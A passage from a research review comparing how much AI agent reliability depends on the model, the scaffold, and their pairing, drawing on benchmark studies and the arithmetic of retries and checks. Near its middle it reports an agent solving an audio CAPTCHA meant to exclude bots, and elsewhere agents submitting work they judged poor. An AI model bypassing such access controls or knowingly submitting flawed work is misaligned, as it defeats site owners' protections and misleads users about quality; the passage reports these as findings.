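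METR then used a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to show how much a result depends on the particular sample. Two equally good scaffolds should each win about half of the redraws. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, nearly an exact tie. Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements from the commercial products either.

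Transcripts suggest why such heavily engineered products failed to win. People usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but METR's tasks involve no user. Even so, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering the user further help. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes completed its to-do list, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

METR lists several limitations. It adapted the two products only roughly, and it thinks that extra prompting against giving up early might have helped moderately. It tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version tuned for Codex. The token budget mattered less, since a fourfold increase for Claude Code barely changed the horizon. The comparison also slightly favoured METR's own scaffolds, because METR compared each product with the scaffold that had seemed better for its model in preliminary measurements (ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for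 GPT-5). Time horizons are also noisy, so there could still be a moderate difference that METR didn't detect.

A scaffold from the model's own developer gave no consistent advantage in another test. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared such scaffolds with Inspect, a generic scaffold, on 570 cases with three runs each. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its own company's scaffold than in Inspect, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower in ZCode, the scaffold its developer promotes. Both differences were statistically significant.

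### Larger grids of models and scaffolds

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits every guest, in folders full of outdated and conflicting files. The tests covered twelve models and five scaffolds, with 53,100 attempts in total. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across scaffolds. Among the 11 models that ran in every scaffold, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variance in average scores, the scaffold for 0.4%, and the particular pairing of the two, together with noise, for 4%. Several of the researchers help maintain OpenClaw, the scaffold that scored highest, by a hundredth of a point.

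A figure like 95.7% depends heavily on which models are tested, because adding a very weak one raises the share attributed to the model even though the scaffolds stay the same. Among the five highest-scoring models, the model's share was 65.6% and the scaffold's was 16.5%. The top three differed by only 1.1 points on average, while each one's score varied by 5 to 12 points depending on the scaffold. Someone choosing among those three would therefore gain more from picking the right scaffold than the right model.

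Part of the scaffold effect came from how agents reported their work. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but 331 failed only because they did not name the files they had relied on. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts failed for this reason in Codex, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first.

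*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) used much harder tasks, which professionals in 55 fields had adapted from their own completed projects. GPT-5.5 fully solved between 19.1% and 24.0% of them across five scaffolds, a spread of 4.9 points. Fourteen models in a single scaffold, OpenClaw, ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 points. The ratio between these spreads is rough, because a range across fourteen items is usually wider than a range across five, and most configurations ran only once. A closer comparison is less favourable to the model, since Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 7.2 points across three scaffolds, slightly more than the six points that separated it from GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw.

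Two other results from the same benchmark better support the view that the model supplies most of the reliability. Sun and colleagues built a simplified version of OpenClaw without features such as long-term memory, and it performed about as well as the original. They also classified Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attribute these failures mainly to missing professional knowledge. By contrast, the small models that Wang and Huang studied mostly failed by giving up or never starting.

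*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compares three scaffolds across three open-weight models on 642 repaired coding tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 95.6% and 97.7% with every scaffold, so no scaffold had much room to help them. Inkling's 7.5-point gap is about as large as the gain from replacing it with Kimi K3 inside mini-SWE-agent.

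Dan and colleagues attribute 2.7% of the variance to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold. The model's share is far smaller than the 95.7% in ShellBench because the two analyses used different kinds of scores. Koc and colleagues analysed averages over many tasks and attempts, while Dan and colleagues analysed individual passes and failures, where the task itself explains 32% of the variance and most of the rest is unexplained variation between runs. The ratio of the model's share to the scaffold's is more informative, and in Dan and colleagues' analysis the model explains about nine times as much of the variance as the scaffold.

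Some studies disagree. *How good is your harness?* separates the two effects on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and finds that picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites another coding benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, on which the choice of scaffold changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. Liu and Han object that part of the 27.4 points reflects how well the researchers connected each scaffold to the benchmark, since an incomplete connection in the same study caused the 54-point loss mentioned earlier.

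*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that scaffolds matter more than models on long tasks when the models are of comparable strength. According to the paper, an experiment that varied both and found more variation between models than between scaffolds would refute this claim. ShellBench's results for its top five models come close to doing so, but the fifth model scored 11 points below the fourth, so it is doubtful that all five are comparable. The results for the top three support the claim. The dispute is therefore partly about which models to compare, since the model effect must vanish as the models become equally good.

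### mini-SWE-agent across models

mini-SWE-agent offers a simple way to watch the model effect, because the scaffold contains so little. Its predecessor, SWE-agent, appeared in 2024 with commands designed specifically to help models view and edit code. The later version, which its developers present as a 100-line agent, replaced them with an ordinary shell and left the rest to the model.

On Liu and Han's larger set, the same version of mini-SWE-agent solved about 71% of tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 79% with Qwen3.8-27B, 82% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 93% with Claude Opus 5.5. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, its score ranged from 87.2% with Claude Haiku 5.5 to 97.5% with Kimi K3. The best result on that benchmark was 99.4%, from Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. With a strong model, a very thin scaffold is now enough for an agent to solve nearly all of these tasks.

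However, a newer model does not always improve results. On the hard tasks, mini-SWE-agent solved 22 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 21 and 20 with its replacement. Some of the high scores may also come from memorization, because the code repositories and their fixes were public before developers trained these models. An agent that can't look up a fix on the web can still remember it from training.

### A small model on AppWorld

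If scaffolding could replace capability, a well-designed scaffold should bring a small model close to a large one on demanding tasks. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *Three Roles, One Model*, tested this with Qwen3-8B on 168 AppWorld tasks. They first examined the model's failures and found a recurring sequence of errors. The model calls an app's interface without reading the documentation, gets an error and guesses at the correct parameters. The failed guesses fill its context until it loses its login credentials, then it starts logging in again.

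Their scaffold uses the same model in three roles to break this chain. A summariser compresses the history but copies credentials and important results word for word. The main agent uses the summary to write the next piece of code. A corrector then checks that code against the documentation without access to the conversation, so earlier confusion there cannot affect the check.

With the scaffold, the model's success rate rose from 5.4% to 8.9% (from nine tasks to 15), but the 95% intervals overlap widely. GPT-4o scored 48.8% in the original benchmark paper. All six additional successes were on the easiest of three levels, where the rate rose from 15.8% to 26.3%. The model solved no tasks on the two harder levels, with or without the scaffold. The corrector sometimes made long tasks worse because it had no access to credentials from earlier steps and inserted made-up placeholders.

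McClendon and colleagues also tested a compressed version of the model, whose score rose from 3.0% to 5.9% with the scaffold. Errors in using the apps' interfaces fell from 18% of its failures to 9.5%, while errors in reasoning and planning rose from 26% to 34%. They conclude that the scaffold removed mechanical faults and exposed an underlying weakness in planning. The shift is only suggestive, because another model judged the failures and the paper reports identical baseline counts for the compressed and uncompressed versions.

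This low ceiling comes from a single set-up, in which the uncompressed model had room for only 12,000 tokens of context. McClendon and colleagues cite other work in which the same model, without added memory, averaged about 15% over four attempts at each task. They attribute the gap to the different protocol, but averaging four attempts does not by itself raise the expected score, so their baseline was probably low for some other reason. Their scaffold also relies on the small model to judge and repair its own work, whereas Forge and Mingbird use ordinary software for many of their checks. The result shows that one form of scaffolding did not make up for a weak model, but it does not rule out that another form could.

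### What these comparisons leave out

The main objection to the model view is that nearly all of its evidence comes from comparing working scaffolds with one another, with no unscaffolded model as a baseline. Even mini-SWE-agent executes commands, returns error messages to the model, trims long output and limits the number of steps.

Researchers also repair scaffolds before they compare them. OpenCode normally downloads a search program on first use, which fails offline, so Liu and Han installed it in advance. Without it, OpenCode scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Dan and colleagues patched the test environments in which two scaffolds would not install. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. These repairs make sense when comparing designs, but they remove failures that an ordinary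 user might meet, and they show how much can depend on whether a scaffold works at all.

Whether a scaffold works also depends on the task. *AutoLab* (2026) moved mini-SWE-agent from fixing bugs to making correct programs run faster, where an agent should keep improving its solution for as long as it can. The models tended to submit too early, so *AutoLab* had to rewrite the prompt to discourage this before using the scaffold in its comparison.

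Finally, the products in these studies resemble one another. Sun and colleagues describe Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw as sharing a main loop, a system for building prompts, a common set of tools, helper agents and a way to compress the history. Swapping one for another therefore cannot measure the value of a part they all lack. In *EviACT*, requiring a capable model to pass checks before proceeding added eight points to the score of a scaffold that already worked.

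## The case that reliability belongs to the pairing of model and scaffold

A third group of researchers argues that credit for an agent's reliability can't be divided between the model and the scaffold. Supporters of the scaffold and supporters of the model both assume it can, and disagree only about the shares. The third group argues that the same time limit, editing tool or retry rule can turn one model's failures into successes and make no difference to another. In the notation used earlier, S(m, h₁) − S(m, h₂) depends on m, so no single number describes the scaffold effect. If the dependence is strong enough, changing the scaffold should reverse the ranking of models.

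### Sixty-six configurations

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. They also ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, their developers' own products, for 66 configurations in total. The benchmarks were TUA-Bench (120 general command-line tasks), ALE-CLI (99 professional tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*) and 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

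PI, the leanest of the four scaffolds, gives the model tools to read, write and edit files and run shell commands. OpenHands adds a task tracker and a detector that stops an agent stuck on one action. DeepSeek Harness has 26 tools. openJiuwen is a framework rather than a finished product, so Li and colleagues assembled a coding agent from its parts. The table shows how many of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks each pairing solved.

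| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Claude solved five more tasks than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands, but 11 fewer in DeepSeek Harness, eight fewer in openJiuwen and 19 fewer in PI. A company that tested both models in just one of these four scaffolds would have chosen Claude only if it had used OpenHands.

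The best scaffold also changed with the task. For four of the five models, no single scaffold scored highest on all three benchmarks. Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI but trailed OpenHands by eight points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi was the exception, scoring highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points.

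Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so they could not measure how much the scores would vary on a rerun. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance, but its 19-task deficit in PI is much less likely to be. The openJiuwen results also need some caution, because the researchers built that agent themselves and, on two of the benchmarks, had it remind the model how much time remained.

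### How a scaffold returns a failure

To find out why fit varied, Li and colleagues compared ten pairs of Terminal-Bench 4 runs in which the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in PI. They recorded all 192 signs of failure that the model could have acted on, and what happened next. The model started the response itself in 180 cases. Most often it diagnosed or patched the fault, which worked 116 times out of 133. The models could usually repair a failure once they knew about it, so much depended on whether the scaffold returned the failure in a form they could use.

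In one task, Kimi had to move a text box in an image. It ran a script in the image editor GIMP without the instruction to quit, which left GIMP waiting for input. PI's shell has no default time limit, so the command never returned, Kimi had no chance to check for an output file, and the run reached its 40-minute deadline without one. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout error. Kimi worked out that the script never quit, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and passed. It was partly luck that the file existed.

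PI has no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 runs in it across Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench stalled on a command that never returned. The missing default affects GPT-6 Astra little, because it sets its own limit on more than half of its shell calls in PI. OpenHands ended 55 runs because the agent kept repeating a failing action, and only one of those runs scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi was sending an edit call without a required argument. Kimi avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

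Supporters of the scaffold view describe these same mechanical faults. But each fault does damage only when the model has a habit that the scaffold doesn't handle, so the value of each part depends on the other. The evidence comes from a small number of matched pairs, and some failures had another source. In 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench 4, an error in the connection to the model's provider cut a turn short.

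A higher score also does not always mean better behaviour. On one TUA-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. In PI, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen, it stopped and asked the user to solve it. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, with a score of zero. openJiuwen automatically sent a message to continue working, twice, and the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and completed the task, though many companies would prefer an agent that stopped when it met the CAPTCHA.

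### Splitting a score into three parts

Terminal-Bench 4 has results for Claude and GPT-6 Astra, each run in both OpenHands and PI. This two-by-two design is the smallest that can separate the effects of the model, the scaffold and their pairing.

| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.14% | 30.16% | 43.65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.21% | 60.32% | 54.76% |
| Average | 53.17% | 45.24% | 49.21% |

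The two models' averages lie 5.6 points either side of the overall average of 49.2%, and the two scaffolds' averages lie 4.0 points either side. If these model and scaffold effects simply added up, Claude in OpenHands would score 49.2 − 5.6 + 4.0, or 47.6%. It scored 57.1%, which is 9.5 points higher. GPT-6 Astra in PI also scored 9.5 points above its predicted score, and the other two pairings scored 9.5 points below theirs. This interaction between model and scaffold is larger than either separate effect. When the three effects are squared to compare variances, the interaction accounts for about two thirds of the variance among the four scores.

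Claude's lead over GPT-6 Astra changes by 38 points between the two scaffolds. If every attempt is treated as independent, the standard error of that change is about 12 points, so chance alone would rarely produce an interaction this large. Selection is a more serious problem, because this two-by-two table has the largest interaction of the 60 that can be formed from five models and four scaffolds.

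Applying the same method to all five models and four scaffolds gives a fairer picture.

| Share of the variance in average scores | Model | Scaffold | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| ALE-CLI | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |

On Terminal-Bench 4 the model dominates, because the weakest model solved at most six tasks and the strongest at least 31. Chance could account for up to about half of the 10% in the last column. On the other two benchmarks the models are closer together and the three shares are roughly equal. The pairing therefore matters at least about as much as the scaffold on all three benchmarks, but it outweighs the model only when the models are fairly similar.

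Models also differ in how much their scores depend on the scaffold. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four scaffolds on 67 office tasks that mix several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four scaffolds. Each figure is the best of three runs, which raises the scores of inconsistent pairings most, so the true gap for Claude may be wider.

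### Why credit depends on the order

When the model and scaffold interact, we also can't divide credit between them without choosing which to count first. Zambelli's figures for Forge, the scaffold of checks and corrections described earlier, are an example. The last entry is approximate.

| | Without Forge | With Forge |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model | 53% | 99% |
| Best commercial model | 87% | about 100% |

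Adding the Forge scaffold and upgrading to the larger model together raise the score by 47 points. If a developer adds Forge first, it contributes 46 points and the larger model contributes one. If the developer upgrades the model first, the upgrade contributes 34 points and Forge contributes 13. Both accounts are correct. Forge and the larger model fix many of the same failures, and the gain from fixing those failures is counted toward whichever change comes first.

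The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings, deals with this by averaging each part's contribution over every possible order of adding the parts. It gives the scaffold (46 + 13) / 2 = 29.5 points and the model (34 + 1) / 2 = 17.5, which add up to the full 47. This treats the two parts alike, but weighting the two orders equally is a convention about fairness rather than a finding about agents. The 29.5-point average doesn't describe the choice facing either a developer who already has the small model, for whom Forge adds 46 points, or one who already pays for the best commercial model, for whom it adds 13.

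The Shapley values also depend on which models are compared. The weakest commercial model in Zambelli's test completed 49% of its runs without Forge. If it too reached about 100% with Forge, the scaffold's Shapley value would be 48.5 points and the model's would be −1.5.

The split also depends on which parts are included in the calculation. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) applied the Shapley value inside a scaffold by testing an 8B model with all 32 combinations of five components. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, tool use earned 19.4 points and reflection (having the model review its own work) earned 6.5, while planning cost 5.7. The five values add up to 24 points, the full scaffold's score. The model received no credit because it was not one of the parts included. The values are averages, so they don't show which components work well together. Tools, reasoning and reflection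 scored 43% without the other two components, compared with 24% for the full set.

### Whether a failure has a culprit

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent's failures come from its model or its scaffold. They ran four models in four scaffolds on up to six benchmarks and repeated every task four times, which avoids the main weakness of the 66-configuration study.

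The ranking of two models reversed when the scaffold changed. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax M3 solved 63% in OpenCode and DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 32%. In Codex, MiniMax fell to 31% and DeepSeek rose to 36%. Across all 16 pairings on these tasks, the model, the scaffold and the pairing each account for about a third of the variance.

Liu and Han selected their hard tasks in the same way and found almost no difference between scaffolds. The two studies have similar results where they overlap. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode solved 11 of the 45 tasks in each of Liu and Han's runs and an average of ten in this study. The large swings come from MiniMax and Kimi in the Codex and DeepAgents scaffolds, and Liu and Han tested none of these models or scaffolds. A finding that scaffolds are interchangeable may therefore hold only for the models and scaffolds tested.

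Zhang and colleagues recorded whether a run ended normally with something the grader could score, and separately whether it solved the task, rather than assigning each failure to a single cause. When a run crashes or times out, they suggest checking the tool interface or error recovery. They suggest checking the final submission when a run ends normally but produces nothing usable, and planning or the step from intention to action when it ends normally with a wrong answer.

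Kimi K2.7 shows how far apart the two measures can be. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that spans several simulated days, it produced these results:

| Scaffold | Runs that ended validly | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100% | 12 |
| Pi | 99% | 12 |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70 |
| DeepAgents | 53% | 59 |

In Codex and Pi, Kimi ended its runs cleanly but achieved almost nothing. Judged on those runs alone, it would look incapable of the work, but the same weights scored 70 in OpenCode. The cause of this gap of nearly 60 points is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues found one suspicious pattern, in which Kimi stated an action in its reasoning but then returned no tool call or text. This happened in 41% of runs in Pi, 7% in Codex and none in the other two scaffolds. But the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones, so the pattern cannot explain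 the gap. *From Evidence to Action* found that changing the scaffold often altered the type of failure more than the overall rate, so even two pairings with equal scores may need different fixes.

The same study also contains the best argument against overstating the importance of pairings. Zhang and colleagues chose a scaffold using the results for two models and then tried it on a third, and this method picked OpenCode every time. OpenCode was the best overall choice for two of the three models, and for the third it scored only 2.7 points below the best scaffold on a 100-point index. A good general-purpose scaffold can therefore serve several models well. It was less dependable across tasks, reaching about 87% of the score of the best scaffold for each benchmark.

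### Publishing the scaffold with the score

If a score belongs to the pairing of model and scaffold, a leaderboard that names only the model is incomplete. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes that every published result come with a Harness Card describing the scaffold under seven headings: where the agent runs and with what budget, its tools, its handling of context, its loop and retry rules, its logs, its checks, and its permissions. Anyone comparing models would either use one named scaffold for all of them or vary both the model and the scaffold and report the interaction. The second approach would need at least two models, each tested in the same two scaffolds, with everything else fixed.

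The proposal draws on *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks and tried more than one scaffold on several of the benchmarks. It compared SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for repairing code, with the team's own generalist scaffold on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | 54% | 46% |
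| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 54% | 24% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% |

Four configurations that tied in SWE-Agent ranged from 6% to 46% in the generalist scaffold. But the generalist did better on GAIA, where it scored 64% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet while a specialised research scaffold scored 36%. The better scaffold also differed between model families. On a test of web browsing, GPT-5 scored ten points higher in the SeeAct scaffold than in Browser-Use, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored three points higher in Browser-Use.

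*Stop Comparing LLM Agents* cites the 34-point gap between scaffolds for GPT-5, the 48-point gap for o4-mini and a 34-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and calls them much larger than the spread between models in either scaffold. That is true of those three models but not of the full results, in which models scored from 0% to 54% in SWE-Agent and from 0% to 46% in the generalist scaffold. Some of the gaps may also reflect faulty connections. OpenAI's o3 solved 46% of the tasks in SWE-Agent and none in the generalist scaffold, at a cost of $586.

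The paper's own experiment tested three models with similar leaderboard scores in each of three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The scaffolds ranged from a minimal one without retries or checks to a full one with both. Every model improved with each step up in scaffold, gaining 8.5 to 13 points in total. When the variance is split as before, the scaffold accounted for 88% of it, the pairing for 9% and the model for 3%. On Terminal-Bench 4, where the models were much further apart, the model accounted for 88%.

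The paper also counts six reversals of rank in nine comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The models' scores were so close that random ordering would produce four or five reversals, and two of the six would have disappeared if a single attempt out of 200 had gone the other way.

One objection to the proposal is that everyone could use a standard scaffold. That would make scores comparable, but the choice of scaffold would favour some models. With PI, GPT-6 Astra would beat Claude on Terminal-Bench 4 by 30 points, but with OpenHands it would lose by eight. Another objection is that customers buy the whole agent, so separating its parts is artificial. The paper accepts this for decisions about deployment and argues for separating them only when someone presents a score as a ranking of models.

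Disclosing the details of a scaffold does not show how a given model will behave in it. A card for PI could have listed the lack of a time limit on shell commands, but only running the models showed that this would stop Kimi and barely affect GPT-6 Astra.

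## What external checks and retries can and cannot add

Scaffolding is most likely to make an agent reliable when a check outside the model can distinguish correct results from incorrect ones. Supporters of the scaffold view rely heavily on checks and retries, and simple arithmetic shows how much these can help and where they stop working.

### Retries with a perfect check

Suppose a model gets a step right with probability p, a check always recognises whether the step is right, and the scaffold allows r retries. If the attempts are independent, the step's chance of success is pass@k with k = r + 1, or

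1 − (1 − p)^(r+1).

At p = 0.95, one retry raises the success rate per step to 99.75%, and two raise it to 99.99%. These small gains compound over a long task. An agent completes a hundred such steps 0.6% of the time with no retries, 78% with one retry per step, and 99% with two.

The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so the whole gain comes from the scaffold. But the model determines how many retries the scaffold needs. A model that gets each step right half the time needs 12 retries per step to reach the same 99%, and a model that never gets a step right gains nothing. The formula also assumes that the scaffold can undo a failed attempt, which is possible for an overwritten file but not for a sent email.

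### Tasks of unequal difficulty

As with pass^k, a benchmark's average is the wrong number to put into this formula. Suppose an agent solves 80% of a benchmark. If it has an 80% chance of solving each task (p = 0.8), one checked retry raises the score to 96%. If it always solves 80% of the tasks and always fails the other 20%, the score stays at 80% however many retries the scaffold allows. Running the benchmark once does not show which case applies.

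Real benchmarks fall in between. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed thousands of attempts by the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 128 competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark. The model's average success rate per problem was 27%. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Its measured success rates on the individual problems imply 61% instead, because it almost never solved 44 of the problems.

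*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how failure rates fall with repeated attempts. On any one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. The average over many problems shrinks much more slowly if enough of them have success rates close to zero, because those problems stay unsolved long after the rest. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of ten straight failures is 1/11, or 9%. If every problem has a success rate of 0.5, that chance is 0.1%.

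Switching to a second model between attempts has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on the MATH problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, but would have added five if their failures had been independent. Complete agents also share failures. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not solved by any of the 175 agent systems in the benchmark's public records, and about 41 more were solved by fewer than 5% of them.

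To learn what retries will add, a developer has to run each task several times and see how much the results vary. GPT-5's consistent failures in METR's repeated runs suggest that many would remain after plain retries.

### Repeated sampling

The simplest way to use a check is to generate many complete solutions and keep one that passes. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt. With 250 attempts, it solved 56% at least once, more than the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system at the time.

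Retrying a less expensive model could also solve more tasks for less money than running a stronger model once. In the same scaffold, five attempts per task with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of tasks for about $11 in total, while one attempt solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When computation was held equal, the better choice between a small and a large model depended on the task. Many attempts by an 8B Llama model beat fewer attempts by the 70B version on MATH, but the 70B version was almost always better on competitive programming problems.

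These scores are upper bounds on what a user would get, because the successful repairs were identified using the benchmark's own tests. A developer with a new bug does not have the tests that will be used to judge the fix. On MATH, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems solved at least once from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the researchers chose one answer without an answer key, by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

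Better checks are more likely to pick a correct attempt. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a model to predict the test results of a proposed repair without running the code. An agent that solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified on one attempt reached 68.2% when this model chose among eight attempts. Two earlier learned checks, also choosing among eight attempts by the same agent, reached only 59.4% and 59.6%, almost nine points lower.

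### Checks that miss errors

Most practical checks make mistakes of their own. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong results that the check rejects, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct results that it rejects. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability p(1 − f), and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). In every other case, the scaffold rejects it and tries again. With unlimited retries, something eventually passes, and it is correct with probability

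p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

The number of retries doesn't appear in this expression. More retries make it more likely that some attempt passes the check, but they don't make a passing attempt more likely to be correct. The table shows the limit for a check with no false alarms.

| Catch rate | Accepted work that is correct, p = 0.8 | Chance of completing 100 steps, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
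| 0 | 80% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 59% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

An agent with a perfect check and one retry per step completes a hundred-step task more often (78%) than an agent with unlimited retries and a check that catches 90% of errors (59%).

False alarms matter less when retries take little time and money. If the check with a catch rate of 0.9 also rejected half of all correct work, the 98% in the table would fall to 95%, but the average number of attempts would nearly double. When no retries are left, each false alarm loses correct work. Iyengar examined an agent that solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on one attempt. Using a language model to judge and filter its repairs cut this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. The best policy was to use no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter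 one for four or more.

Some incorrect work passes even well-established tests. Miranda, Daruru and colleagues note in *VeriBench* that developers of coding benchmarks have repeatedly had to strengthen them, and that each new version exposed bugs in code that had passed the last one. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that some solutions passed an automatic check but failed a manual one. The gap between the two checks persisted however many solutions the model generated, and was larger on harder problems.

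In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry programming problems until a solution passed a basic set of tests, then checked that solution against a much larger set. Among solutions that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. If a weak model's accepted solutions are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, no number of retries will let the weak model match the strong one. Several of the weak models they tested could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

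They also assigned a penalty to wrong solutions that pass the checks. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a solution that passes only after many attempts is more likely to be wrong. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. When the penalty for a wrong solution is larger than the benefit of a correct one, the best number for a weak model can be zero.

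The catch rate also depends on the model being checked. Iyengar found that the basic tests in one of these benchmarks caught 98.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but only 69% of those by GPT-4o, whose errors are presumably subtler. The stronger model's accepted work can still be more reliable because it makes far fewer errors. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, the formula would give 88% for the weak model's accepted work and 97% for the strong one's. Because the catch rate changes with the model, a developer who upgrades the model has to measure the check again. Supporters of the pairing view emphasise this kind of interaction, which arises even when the check is an ordinary test suite.

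Adding more judges does not reliably help either. Iyengar studied eight language models that judged answers to 500 MATH problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, but final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine judgements raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

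### A check measured inside a product

Few developers publish how often their checks catch errors. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports this for Leni, a commercial agent for business analysis. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, Leni used Claude Opus 4.6 to edit each workbook. The scaffold then recalculated every formula in LibreOffice, a separate spreadsheet program, and read the values back. A small model with about four billion parameters compared these values with the task's requirements. If it flagged a discrepancy, Opus attempted a repair.

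The check ran on 397 tasks. Opus had produced a correct workbook on 357 of them, and the check flagged none of these. It flagged eight of the 40 wrong workbooks (a catch rate of 0.20), and Opus repaired six of those eight (a fix rate of 0.75). The six repairs add 1.5 percentage points to the success rate across all 400 tasks.

The whole system scored 91.25%, 11 points above Opus alone. Verification supplied only 1.5 of those points, and the prompt and the rest of the scaffold supplied the other 9.5. This split is approximate. The baseline for Opus alone is a leaderboard entry that used a three-line prompt, and Dastidar did not rerun it. The version without the external check also had the model validate its own work, so some of the 9.5 points may come from that self-checking. The count of six repairs is more dependable because Dastidar observed them directly within one run. Dastidar works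 for the company that sells Leni and designed it around verification, so there was no incentive to report a small contribution from verification.

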